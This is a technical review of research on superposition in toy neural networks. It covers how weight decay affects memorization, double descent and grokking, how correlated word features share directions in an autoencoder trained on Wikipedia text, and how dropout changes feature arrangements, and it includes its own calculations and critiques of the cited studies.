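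The differences in test loss are small when m = 2. Since every input has length 1, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Storing five of 10,000 equally common features can lower that by at most 0.05%. Test loss peaked at about 1.01, so the models in the middle range did slightly worse on new inputs than a model that always outputs zero.

### What the strength of decay changes

The default decay coefficient was 0.01, which is weak. If AdamW multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, as PyTorch's version does, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 22% of its size over the run. At a coefficient of 1.0, the same weight would shrink by a factor of about 70 billion.

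Henighan and colleagues varied the weight decay coefficient in models with m = 4, which train more reliably than those with m = 2. Weaker decay and longer training both raised the peak in test loss, and a coefficient of 1.0 removed it.

Strong decay may remove the peak by making the model store features instead of examples, or only by shrinking the outputs toward zero, which keeps the test loss near 1 whatever the model has stored. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at the stored directions.

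Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, did this in a follow-up published with the paper. He first replicated the main experiment at m = 2, using the published training procedure, and found the same three regimes. His middle range was wider, from about 100 to 20,000 examples, and his test losses there reached 5,000, compared with 1.01 in the paper. Neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy, so readers probably shouldn't rely much on the height of the peak.

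Jermyn then asked what determines the dataset size at which models begin to store features. One hypothesis was that memorization fails at that size, for instance because decay limits how large the weights can get. If so, models trained with stronger decay should start storing features at smaller dataset sizes. The other hypothesis was that the dataset must contain each feature several times, in different combinations, before the model can tell the features apart.

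He trained models with different decay rates and recorded the largest dimensionality that any feature reached. This value jumps when the model starts storing features, and the jump came at the same dataset size for every decay rate. When he varied the sparsity instead, the jump came once each feature had appeared about ten times, or

T(1 − S) ≈ 10

For S = 0.999 this means about 10,000 examples. The results favour the second hypothesis, but the curves lined up less well in models with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn suspected that the hypothesis was not the full explanation.

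A second replication fits the same rule. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features and a sparsity of 0.99, and the transition occurred with a dataset ten times smaller. He changed the number of features and the sparsity together, so we can't tell from his result which of them mattered. He also found double descent in networks with separate encoding and decoding weights and in networks trained with a classification loss.

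In these models, the amount of data determined whether examples or features were in superposition, and weight decay affected how high the test loss was at intermediate amounts of data. The usual measures can fail to distinguish memorized examples from learned features. A model that has memorized five examples and a model that has learned five features both have a pentagon in the hidden layer, so counting directions in the activations gives five for each. Only the learned features describe anything about new inputs. Understanding a penalty's effect on superposition therefore requires checking what the stored directions represent as well as how many there are.

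A single model can also store both. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model stored that example and four features, instead of a fifth feature. When more than five examples were repeated, the model stored five of them and no features. He reasoned that learning a feature helps on the T(1 − S) inputs that contain it, while memorizing an example that appears R times helps with its n(1 − S) active features, R times over. Memorizing therefore helps more when R exceeds some constant times T/n, whatever the sparsity. At larger values of T/n, the trained models switched to memorizing near R = 0.4T/n, but at small values they needed more repeats.

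Memorized examples can be looked for even in an ordinary network, where nobody knows the true features, because the training examples are known. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, did this in a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. For each example, he searched for the direction that gave it the highest dimensionality. Most examples scored about the same, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be odd-looking digits. He considered this suggestive but far from conclusive.

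### Grokking: when a network replaces memorized examples

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Grokking usually appears in small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. It is a stronger test of whether weight decay can change what a network stores, because the network moves from memorized answers to a general rule within one training run.

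Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that weight decay favours whichever solution produces confident answers with the smallest weights. They found that a memorizing solution needs larger weights as the dataset grows, as in the polygon calculation above, while a general rule does not. Above a critical dataset size, the general rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorizing does. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both solutions, so it should leave the critical size unchanged.

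Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the data until they generalized, then continuing on a small subset. Below a certain subset size the networks returned to memorizing, and the curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. The dataset size at which Jermyn's models switched also didn't depend on the strength of decay. But he attributed the switch to how often features recur, while Varma and colleagues attribute theirs to the size of the weights each solution needs.

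The strength of weight decay does affect how long the change takes. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained small transformers to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, using six decay coefficients with three random seeds each. The table gives the average number of steps before addition reached 90% accuracy on new inputs, and that number multiplied by the coefficient.

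| Weight decay | Steps to generalize | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | – |

The product is nearly constant from 0.1 to 0.5, so halving the decay roughly doubles the wait. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived this inverse relationship in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. In their theory, decay keeps the network from fitting its training targets exactly. The remaining error is proportionally largest where the current features are weakest, and training on it continues to improve those features after the network classifies its training data correctly. They confirmed the timing in a grid of thousands of small networks. With too much decay, the networks failed to generalize, and with still more they couldn't fit even the training data. The paper also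 points out that linear models with fixed features can follow the same law, so timing alone doesn't show that decay has changed any features.

The inverse law isn't universal either. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs and found that the time to generalize scaled as the decay coefficient to the power −0.64, rather than the −1 of an inverse law. The time fell much faster with the share of the data used for training, scaling as that share to the power −2.04.

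The evidence that grokking requires weight decay is less conclusive than Xu's bottom row suggests. His runs without decay lasted 50,000 to 250,000 steps, and the shorter ones would have been too short to show grokking even with a decay of 0.1. Varma and colleagues acknowledged earlier reports of grokking without decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalization persists without it. Decay is probably one of several pressures that can move a network away from memorized answers.

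Two studies looked more directly at what the network stores. Bereska and colleagues tracked the number of effective features in a network with 48 hidden neurons as it learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. The number fell sharply just as the network began to generalize. They interpret this as the network replacing many superposed features, which stored individual answers, with a compact representation of the rule. That matches the toy autoencoder's move from storing examples to storing features, but the evidence is a single run with a decay coefficient of 0.0002, so it can't show that decay caused the drop.

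*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies networks that represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. After a network memorizes the training data, each neuron has one dominant frequency and remnants of others. Weight decay then removes the remnants, leaving each neuron close to a single frequency, and the test loss drops sharply. This is the clearest case here of decay changing what a representation contains, although it concerns the frequencies in each neuron rather than the number of overlapping features.

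### Overlap in activations and overlap in weights

Xu uses "parameter-space superposition" for overlap in the weights rather than the activations. It means that solutions to several tasks share the same directions of change in the weights. A network can have either kind of superposition without the other. For example, two tasks may depend on the same weight matrix and still produce perpendicular features in the activations.

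To measure overlap in weight space, Xu recorded the weights throughout training and found the main directions in which they had moved since initialization. He then counted how many of these directions (k*) it took to rebuild a network that solved every task with at least 90% accuracy. For two tasks, the average k* was 8.3 at a decay of 0.1, 5.0 at 0.5 and 6.3 at 1.0. For three tasks, it ranged from 6.3 at a decay of 0.3 to 4.3 at the two strongest settings. Xu concludes that stronger decay packs the solutions more tightly, and sees a parallel with superposition in activations.

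The parallel is doubtful. In the toy autoencoder, stronger decay leaves fewer features and less overlap, whereas tighter packing in weight space would mean more overlap. Also, k* does not count features. The total change from the initial weights to the final ones is a single vector, so one well-chosen direction would always rebuild the final network exactly. A k* of 5 or 8 therefore depends on the path training took as well as the solution it reached.

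Other measurements of the weights don't settle the matter. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that generalization coincided with a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions they use, and found no low-rank solution in grokking runs without decay. In Xu's networks, by contrast, keeping only 64 of the 128 independent directions in each matrix's change since initialization reduced accuracy to chance. The two studies measured different quantities on different tasks, so both may be right. Even a clear fall in rank wouldn't mean less superposition, because a lower-rank matrix confines its features to fewer dimensions, which increases overlap unless the number of features also falls.

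## Weight decay when features are correlated, as words in text are

In the autoencoder experiments so far, each feature was active independently. Words in real text are correlated, so a passage that contains "December" is more likely than average to contain "Christmas". When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help reconstruction instead of only causing errors, and weight decay may then favour overlap. With independent features, weight decay left fewer features and less overlap.

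Correlations may also explain which features end up close together. *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that accounts based on superposition are incomplete because they don't explain why feature directions lie where they do. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training the toy autoencoder on real text.

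### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded very common words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines, with x_i = 1 if word i appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise, so there are n = 10,000 features and the inputs don't record word order. The model is the usual x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and its main versions have widths m from 200 to 1,000.

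Prieto and colleagues trained on 1,621,198 chunks and kept 180,133 for validation. The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists 1,801,350 lines in the training part of WikiText-103. Together, the two sets have 19 fewer chunks than that, which is exactly the number of 20-line windows produced by moving the window one line at a time. Neighbouring chunks therefore share 19 of their 20 lines. If they split the chunks at random, almost every validation chunk has a near-copy in the training set, and a good validation score is weak evidence of good performance on new text. The overlap probably doesn't explain the arrangement of the directions, though, because they found similar clusters and circles with non-overlapping chunks from another collection, OpenWebText.

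### How overlap can help

When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was 0.2 instead of 1. In real chunks, words such as "December" and "Day" have positive overlaps with it and raise its readout. In 81% of the validation chunks containing "Christmas", the other words brought the readout closer to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The bias and the ReLU keep the same overlaps from producing a false "Christmas" whenever "December" appears. Suppose that "Christmas" has a squared norm of 0.6 and a bias of −0.4, and that "December" and "Day" together add 0.4. These numbers are invented to match the measured 0.2:

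| Words in the chunk | Sum before the ReLU | Output for "Christmas" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Christmas, December, Day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| December, Day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost is a weak readout when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

In the hidden layer, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, and the vector for "Christmas" points roughly towards December. Months on opposite sides of the circle have opposite effects on the readout for "Christmas", so when a chunk of text mentions all twelve, together they add almost nothing to it.

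The readout of a rarer word can depend almost completely on the other words in the input. Prieto and colleagues score each word by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the word's variance. A perfect readout scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on validation chunks, but close to zero when each word was the only one in the input.

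Elhage and colleagues saw part of this in 2022. Their toy models gave correlated features perpendicular directions when there was room and placed them close together when there was less. With room for only one of two correlated features a and b, the model stored their combination (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference. As they made the features denser, the solution became principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most. Prieto and colleagues point out that PCA made the two features in each correlated pair indistinguishable. Each word is partially correlated with many others, so it can have its own mixture of shared directions.

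They also varied the number of hidden dimensions, using 12 artificial features with correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as a linear model does. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, a pattern familiar from independent features. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

### Why decay should favour shared directions

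Prieto and colleagues' argument about decay compares the sum of squared weights, ‖W‖², for two ways of storing the words:

1. If the model stores each word separately and uses the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a squared norm of about 1. The total ‖W‖² is then about n.
2. If the inputs vary almost entirely along m directions, the model can instead project each input onto those directions. WᵀW is then a projection matrix, which leaves the m directions unchanged and sends everything perpendicular to them to zero.
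3. A projection onto m directions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its diagonal entries add up to m. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared feature norms, so ‖W‖² = m.
4. Weight decay acts against large ‖W‖², so it favours the projection if the two solutions reconstruct about equally well.

With n = 10,000 words and m = 800 directions, the total squared norm is about 10,000 for separate storage and 800 for the projection, which is 12.5 times less. In the projection, the average word has a squared norm of 0.08 and a norm of 0.28. Reconstruction is still exact if the inputs lie in those 800 directions. On average, 8% of a word's readout comes from its own direction and 92% comes from the other words.

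Some of the usual measures of superposition fail here. A norm of 0.28 is below the 1/2 cutoff for counting a feature as represented, so most of these perfectly reconstructed words would count as dropped. The number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖², is exactly 1, as if no features overlapped. Capacity reflects the sharing. For a projection it equals the squared norm, so the average word has 0.08 of a dimension.

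The projection is accurate only because the words are correlated. Shi and colleagues show that when n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions loses at least (n − m)/n of the total variance, which is 92% here.

The argument leaves out a third option, storing 800 words separately and dropping the other 9,200. This is roughly what decay produced when features were independent. It also gives a ‖W‖² of 800, so the norm alone can't explain why a model would choose shared directions. The reconstruction error can explain it, because dropping words is also a projection onto m directions, the axes of the words that remain, and PCA has the lowest error of any such projection. When features are independent, the main directions of the data are individual features, so PCA drops the least variable ones. Decay may therefore favour the same kind of solution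 in both cases, with the correlations determining whether the m directions stand for single words or mixtures of words.

For a model without a ReLU, there is an exact result. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, put a squared penalty of strength λ on both the encoder and the decoder. They proved that the best model keeps at most m main directions of the data and multiplies each by

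1 − λ/σ²

where σ² is the total variance of the data along that direction. It drops any direction whose σ² is below λ. The formula has the same form as the one for a single isolated feature under weight decay, but with directions of the data in place of features.

Correlated words can therefore pass the threshold together when none of them could alone. For example, if ten words each have variance v and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, their shared direction has a variance of 2.8v, and the nine directions that distinguish the words have a variance of 0.8v each. If λ is 2v, the penalty would remove all ten words if they were independent. Because they are correlated, the model keeps the shared direction, whose variance is above λ, and loses only the other nine.

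Kunin and colleagues' theorem applies to a squared penalty in the loss, so AdamW may behave differently. A ReLU also makes other solutions possible. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when a ReLU model uses constructive interference and when it filters out interference.

### Clusters with and without decay

To see how the models arranged the words, Prieto and colleagues used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbours together. They coloured the 4,000 most frequent words by category, such as verbs, proper names and sports. They had used a language model to generate the categories, then corrected them by hand.

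At m = 200, the categories formed distinct clusters. At m = 800 the clusters were weaker, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They also found that the clusters remained visible over a wider range of widths with a decay coefficient of 4 than with 0. If the optimizer was PyTorch's AdamW, a coefficient of 4 removed 0.4% of each weight per step at the starting learning rate of 0.001. A comparison of two settings can't show how the effect grows with decay or whether ordinary amounts of decay are enough to produce it.

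The main evidence that weight decay favours shared directions is the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found in UMAP plots. UMAP is a reasonable choice for finding clusters, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), although the distances between clusters on the map are unreliable. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to confirm by experiment anything they see in a UMAP plot. Prieto and colleagues also found the clusters with two other mapping methods, including t-SNE. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites evidence that both t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresent clusters, so agreement between them is only mildly reassuring.

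More importantly, these maps compare only the angles between directions. The argument for decay is about their lengths, and the maps can't show whether decay brought ‖W‖² down towards 800. Decay could also have sharpened the clusters simply by erasing what was left of the random initial weights. A direct test would compare ‖W‖² in models with and without decay.

For changes in width, Prieto and colleagues measured overlap numerically. They added up the squared overlaps within a group of words and took the square root, which gives zero when all the directions are perpendicular. As they widened the hidden layer, the overlap among the months disappeared before the overlap among the Roman numerals, which are rarer. Taking the same measurement at decay coefficients of 0 and 4 would test the claim about decay much more directly than a map can.

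Longer chunks contained more active words, but fewer principal components were enough to cover 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. How much the words share directions therefore depends partly on the choice of 20 lines per chunk.

The circular arrangement of months is better established than the effect of weight decay, but it isn't evidence for that effect. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from word counts alone, without using weight decay. The paper studies word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the main components of the month vectors are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, which together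 trace a circle.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, because other seasonal words still carried information about that order. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August".

Prieto and colleagues also found circles in networks trained on modular addition, where the inputs were uncorrelated, so a circle isn't always a sign of correlated features. Those networks represented the sine and cosine values that the calculation required.

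### What linear readouts can show

Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another's and a linear decoder can still recover it accurately. If recovery needs a nonlinear decoder, the feature is in nonlinear superposition. They trained a linear decoder to recover the months and got an R² of 0.98. They don't state the width of the model in this test, but the circle of months they show alongside it comes from a model with m = 1,000.

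A high score on this test doesn't require constructive interference. Any nonzero overlap satisfies the definition, so a common word with almost a whole dimension to itself also qualifies. Months are common words, and their directions became nearly perpendicular as the models got wider. The squared norms would help distinguish the two explanations. Reconstructing a month with a squared norm near 1 hardly depends on other words, while reconstructing one with a squared norm of 0.2 and the same R² clearly does.

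The same doubt applies to their count for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 800 dimensions (m = 800) and a threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The 522 were the most frequent words, which are the most likely to get a dimension each, and the model had enough dimensions for all of them. If the test covered all 10,000 words, the other 5,405 did not pass the threshold with either kind of decoder.

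Prieto and colleagues identify this model only as the m = 800 one from their comparison of decay coefficients, which covered both 0 and 4, so the count could belong to either setting. Neither the count nor the R² for the months is a comparison between a model with decay and one without, so they are evidence about superposition in text but not about the effect of decay.

### Sensible clusters of badly reconstructed words

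Words can form sensible clusters even when the model reconstructs them badly. Prieto and colleagues redrew their maps using only words with an R² below 0.3, and these still clustered by meaning at several widths. In the model with m = 200, the science words split into smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although many of them were only partly reconstructed. Prieto and colleagues describe the positions of such words as a best guess from the surrounding words.

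The earlier group of ten correlated words is an extreme case. When the model keeps only the shared direction, all ten words have the same direction, so they would form a perfect cluster on any map. The hidden layer records how many of the ten words are in the chunk but not which ones, so no decoder can identify them. If the model read out the shared direction at full strength, each word would have an R² of 0.28. At λ = 2v, the penalty shrinks that readout to about 29% of full strength, and R² falls to about 0.14.

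The return of clusters under decay therefore has two possible explanations. The model may still recover each word with smaller weights, as the norm argument suggests, or it may have merged related words and lost the differences between them. Comparing how many words exceed a fixed R² at decay coefficients of 0 and 4 would help tell these apart. Kunin and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect merging, because the directions that distinguish related words have the least variance and strong decay removes them first.

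## Dropout on the hidden layer of the toy autoencoder

Dropout noise raises the loss more for some arrangements of features than for others, but it isn't obvious in advance whether this should increase or reduce superposition. Dropout could favor spreading each feature over several neurons, so that losing one neuron does less damage, and features would then have to share neurons. On the other hand, the ReLU can remove interference only if it is small or negative, and noise makes interference harder to remove.

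### Fewer features, lined up with the neurons

In *Superposition and Dropout* (2023), a research hackathon project, Edoardo Pona trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with dropout on the hidden activations and changed nothing else. The main dropout rate was p = 0.4, which Pona called quite aggressive.

With five features in two dimensions and no dropout, the model went from storing two perpendicular features to storing all five in a pentagon as the features became sparser. With dropout, it also stored more features as sparsity rose, but only up to four, arranged as two antipodal pairs. These pairs lined up with the neurons, so each neuron was still polysemantic, carrying one feature as a positive activation and another as a negative one. Alignment with neurons gives each feature its own neuron only if the model doesn't use superposition.

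Pona then trained models with 20 features in five dimensions. When the features were sparse, dropout again reduced superposition. When they were dense and their importance fell off exponentially, the model without dropout gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest, while the model with dropout also stored less important features weakly, with norms well below 1. This allowed some superposition even in dense data. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

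In Pona's experiment, the number of stored features also rose more gradually with sparsity with dropout than without it. Pona thought the change under dropout hardly looked like a phase transition, whereas Elhage and colleagues had found sharp transitions when they varied the importance of one extra feature and the sparsity of all features. Guo and colleagues found that the number of stored features grows continuously even without dropout, but they varied the width of the layer rather than sparsity.

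The models with dropout had a higher loss than those without it, even after more training. At p = 0.15, both the loss and the amount of superposition fell in between. A poorly trained model may not have learned to pack its features yet, so Pona tested whether this explained the reduced superposition by training a model without dropout only until it performed as well as the one with dropout. The model without dropout still showed much more superposition, which makes slow or incomplete training an unlikely explanation, although the control covers only this small autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues later measured fewer effective features under dropout in other networks.

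### How much noise each arrangement picks up

The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report unless a source is named. They assume the usual form of dropout, which divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, and use q = p/(1 − p).

Suppose that only feature i is active, with a value of 1. Neuron k then has activation W_ki, and dropout multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1 and variance q. The readout of feature j uses this neuron with weight W_kj, so it picks up noise with variance q W_ki² W_kj². Adding this up over all readouts and neurons gives

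total noise = q Σ_k W_ki² R_k, with R_k = Σ_j W_kj²

R_k, the sum of the squared weights on neuron k, measures how heavily the features together use that neuron. At p = 0.4, q is 0.67. Two perpendicular features of norm 1 give each of two neurons R_k = 1, for a total noise of 0.67. Five such features arranged in a pentagon give each neuron R_k = 2.5, for a total of 1.67.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the equivalent result for a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode. For uncorrelated inputs with a mean square of 1, training with dropout amounts to minimizing the ordinary squared error plus q Σ_k R_k². They proved that the best solutions give every neuron the same R_k, so the network doesn't depend too much on any one neuron.

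With a linear readout, antipodal pairs also look noisy, with R_k = 2 and a total noise of 1.33. The ReLU at the output removes the noise that one feature in a pair causes in the other's readout. For example, features 1 and 2 might lie in opposite directions on neuron 1, and features 3 and 4 in opposite directions on neuron 2. When feature 1 is active, neuron 1 is positive, or zero if dropout removes it. The readout of feature 2 is therefore never positive, and the ReLU sets it to the correct value of zero. Features 3 and 4 don't use neuron 1, so the only remaining noise is in feature 1's own readout, just as it would be if features 2 and 4 did not exist.

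The table gives the average squared error when one stored feature is active with a value of 1, all norms are 1 and there are no biases.

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Noise with a linear readout, p = 0.4 | Error with a ReLU, no dropout | Error with a ReLU, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features on the neuron axes | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two antipodal pairs on the neuron axes | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
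| Pentagon | 1.67 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

The ReLU helps the pentagon less because dropout can change the sign of an overlap. Two of the pentagon's directions are (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). Their overlap of −0.81 is the sum of about 0.10 from neuron 1 and −0.90 from neuron 2. If dropout removes neuron 2, only the positive part is left, and the ReLU lets it through.

### Shorter features and an inflated measure

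The model can reduce the damage from dropout by shortening its feature directions. Consider a feature that lies entirely on one neuron and has squared norm s, with no bias. With probability 1 − p the neuron survives and the readout is s·x_i/(1 − p). Otherwise the readout is zero. The expected squared error is

x_i² [(1 − p)(1 − s/(1 − p))² + p]

which is lowest at s = 1 − p. The readout is then exactly right whenever the neuron survives. At p = 0.4 the best squared norm is 0.6, for a norm of 0.77, and at p = 0.15 it is 0.85, for a norm of 0.92. The same optimum holds for the aligned antipodal pairs as long as only one feature is active.

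When dropout is switched off after training, this feature reads out as (1 − p)x_i. The resulting squared error is p²x_i², or 16% of the feature's squared value at p = 0.4 and about 2% at p = 0.15. More training can't remove this error, because the short norm minimizes the training loss. This error may partly explain why Pona's models never caught up with the models trained without dropout.

The smaller norms also increase the number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖², just as weight decay can. Pona found that dropout raised this measure when features were sparse, but shrinking every squared norm from 1 to 0.6 alone raises it by a factor of 1.67. In the five-feature model, going from a unit-norm pentagon to unit-norm antipodal pairs raises the measure from 0.40 to 0.50, and shrinking the pairs' squared norms to 0.6 raises it again to 0.83. Most of the increase would therefore come from the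 norms, and m/‖W‖² overstates how much superposition dropout removes.

This correction is needed only if dropout rescales the surviving neurons, and Pona doesn't say whether the experiments used rescaling. Without it, the best squared norm is 1, so the measure needs no correction. The arrangements are the same either way, because multiplying all the weights by √(1 − p) turns a solution without rescaling into the equivalent solution with it.

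Pona's other evidence doesn't have this problem. Plots of the five-feature model show directly that the fifth feature is missing. Capacity would also be a safe measure, since it ignores a uniform change of norm, and so would the count that Guo and colleagues use,

r = (Σ_i ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴

When the model represents exactly k features, all with equal norm, r equals k regardless of that norm. So r is 4 for the two antipodal pairs, both before and after shrinking, and 5 for the pentagon.

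### Why the model stops at antipodal pairs

The table above, which suggests that dropout favors pairs over a pentagon, isn't a fair comparison because it holds the norms at 1 and omits the error from leaving out the fifth feature. The numbers below use the best norms and bias for each arrangement. They assume five equally frequent features whose active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and count only inputs with one active feature. The unit is the error from leaving one feature out completely.

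| Arrangement | Total error, no dropout | Total error, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, fifth feature dropped | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Regular pentagon | 0.24 | 2.45 |

Without dropout, the pentagon is far better because a negative bias filters out most of its positive interference. Dropout noise makes the interference less predictable and the bias much less effective. The pentagon's advantage shrinks from 0.76 to 0.15, so a fifth feature still helps, but much less.

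The pairs can beat the pentagon when features are unequally important. If four features are equally important and the fifth is less important, then without dropout the pairs beat a regular pentagon only when the fifth feature's importance is below about 0.2 times that of the others. At p = 0.4, this threshold rises to about 0.7. The true thresholds are probably somewhat lower, because a pentagon can stretch to suit unequal features. Inputs with several active features should also favour the pairs, because the pentagon has positive overlaps even before dropout. This analysis fits Pona's results reasonably well, but it implies that the comparison at fixed norms (errors of 1.02 for the pentagon and 0.67 for the pairs) exaggerates how strongly dropout favours pairs.

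### Why the pairs line up with neurons

Pona offered a mostly speculative explanation. If a feature is spread over n neurons, dropout drops none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a dropout rate of p = 0.4, this is 0.6 for one neuron, 0.36 for two and 0.13 for four. Dropout is therefore more likely to disturb features that are spread over more neurons, as features in superposition tend to be.

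This counts disturbances but ignores their size. A feature of norm 1 spread evenly over n neurons has noise of variance q/n in its own readout, which at p = 0.4 is 0.67 for one neuron, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for four. Dropout disturbs a spread-out feature more often but less severely, and for a feature on its own the net effect favours spreading. However, spreading harms other features that use the same neurons.

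For antipodal pairs in two dimensions, these two effects cancel. Rotating both pairs together lowers the noise in the active feature's own readout and raises the noise that passes the ReLU in the other pair by the same amount. The total is 0.67 at every angle whenever only one feature is active. Mianjy and colleagues' result doesn't favour the axes either, because the two neurons have equal R_k at every angle.

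In experiments, the preferred angle depends on the dropout rate. In *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, Lewis Smith trained many two-dimensional models with equally important features, each active with probability 0.2, and recorded the direction of each model's longest feature. Without dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle. At low dropout rates they avoided the neuron axes, and above about 50% they lined up with them. Smith had expected dropout either to do little or to push features away from the axes. Both effects weakened or disappeared when the features were dense. According to a comment under the post, the kurtosis of the activations also rises with dropout, whereas activations with no special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3.

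The calculation can reproduce this switch once it includes biases and inputs with two active features. Take four equally important, very rare features in two antipodal pairs with the best squared norm, 1 − p. Each is active with probability P = 1 − S, and its average value when active is μ. Now tilt both pairs away from the neuron axes by a small angle θ, in radians:

- Tilting helps when one feature from each pair is active. If dropout removes one neuron, the other still carries some of both features. This lowers the expected loss by 8P²μ² p(1 − p)θ.
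- Tilting makes a positive bias less useful. An aligned feature disappears from the output whenever dropout removes its neuron, and a small positive bias replaces some of the missing value. A tilted feature often survives in part, and the bias then also adds to the false signal in the other pair. This raises the expected loss by 16P²μ² p²(1 − p)θ.

The loss from tilting is larger than the gain when p is above 1/2, which agrees with Smith's threshold. Below 1/2, some tilt is always better than none. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best tilt is about 20 degrees at p = 0.2 and about 8 degrees at p = 0.4. An 8-degree tilt would be easy to mistake for alignment in a plot, so Pona's aligned features at p = 0.4 don't necessarily conflict with Smith's results.

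Both effects are proportional to P², while the total loss is proportional to P, so the angle changes the loss relatively little when features are rare. The calculation doesn't cover dense features. It also assumes antipodal pairs throughout, but the model may learn a different arrangement at low dropout rates.

Smith also found that dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖², usually rose with dropout, as in Pona's experiment. At some sparsities, however, a low dropout rate reduced this measure. Smith guessed that dropout makes special arrangements, such as antipodal pairs, less favorable. Without dropout, these arrangements keep the measure nearly constant over a range of sparsities, so weakening them could move it in either direction. Shrinking the weights would only raise the measure, so shrinkage can't explain the decreases. In those cases, low dropout rates may have increased the number of stored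 features.

### Weakly stored features in dense data

To explain dropout's unusual effect on dense features of unequal importance, Pona suggested that dropout makes the model rely more on its biases, which dropout doesn't act on, and less on its weights. With smaller weights, overlapping features interfere less, so training penalizes the overlap less.

The shift towards biases is easy to confirm for one feature that is active on every input, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bias can supply the feature's mean of 1/2 without noise, so the weights need to carry only the variation around it, which has variance 1/12. The dropout noise, however, depends on the mean square of the activation, which is four times as large as the variance. The best squared norm is therefore 1/(1 + 4q), or 0.27 at p = 0.4, compared with 0.6 when the feature is sparse.

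Storing minor features that the model otherwise ignores can lower the loss directly, by reducing the noise. Smaller weights reduce the loss from overlap, but that doesn't explain why the model would store these features. Three quarters of the neuron's mean-square activation comes from its average, which carries no information about the input. If the model gives a minor feature a small negative weight on the same neuron, the average activation falls, and the noise falls with it, in proportion to the size of the weight. The interference grows only with the square of the weight, so a small enough weight always lowers the loss.

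This account doesn't rely on the ReLU, which fits Pona's observation of the same weak storage in linear models with dropout. It also suggests why the effect was absent when all features were equally important. Elhage and colleagues noted that on dense data of that kind, a model trained without dropout represents arbitrary directions instead of single features. The model can choose directions in which the average activation cancels, with no increase in loss, so it needs no additional weak features. If the account is right, the weakly stored features should mostly have negative overlaps with the important ones, which would be visible in the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW.

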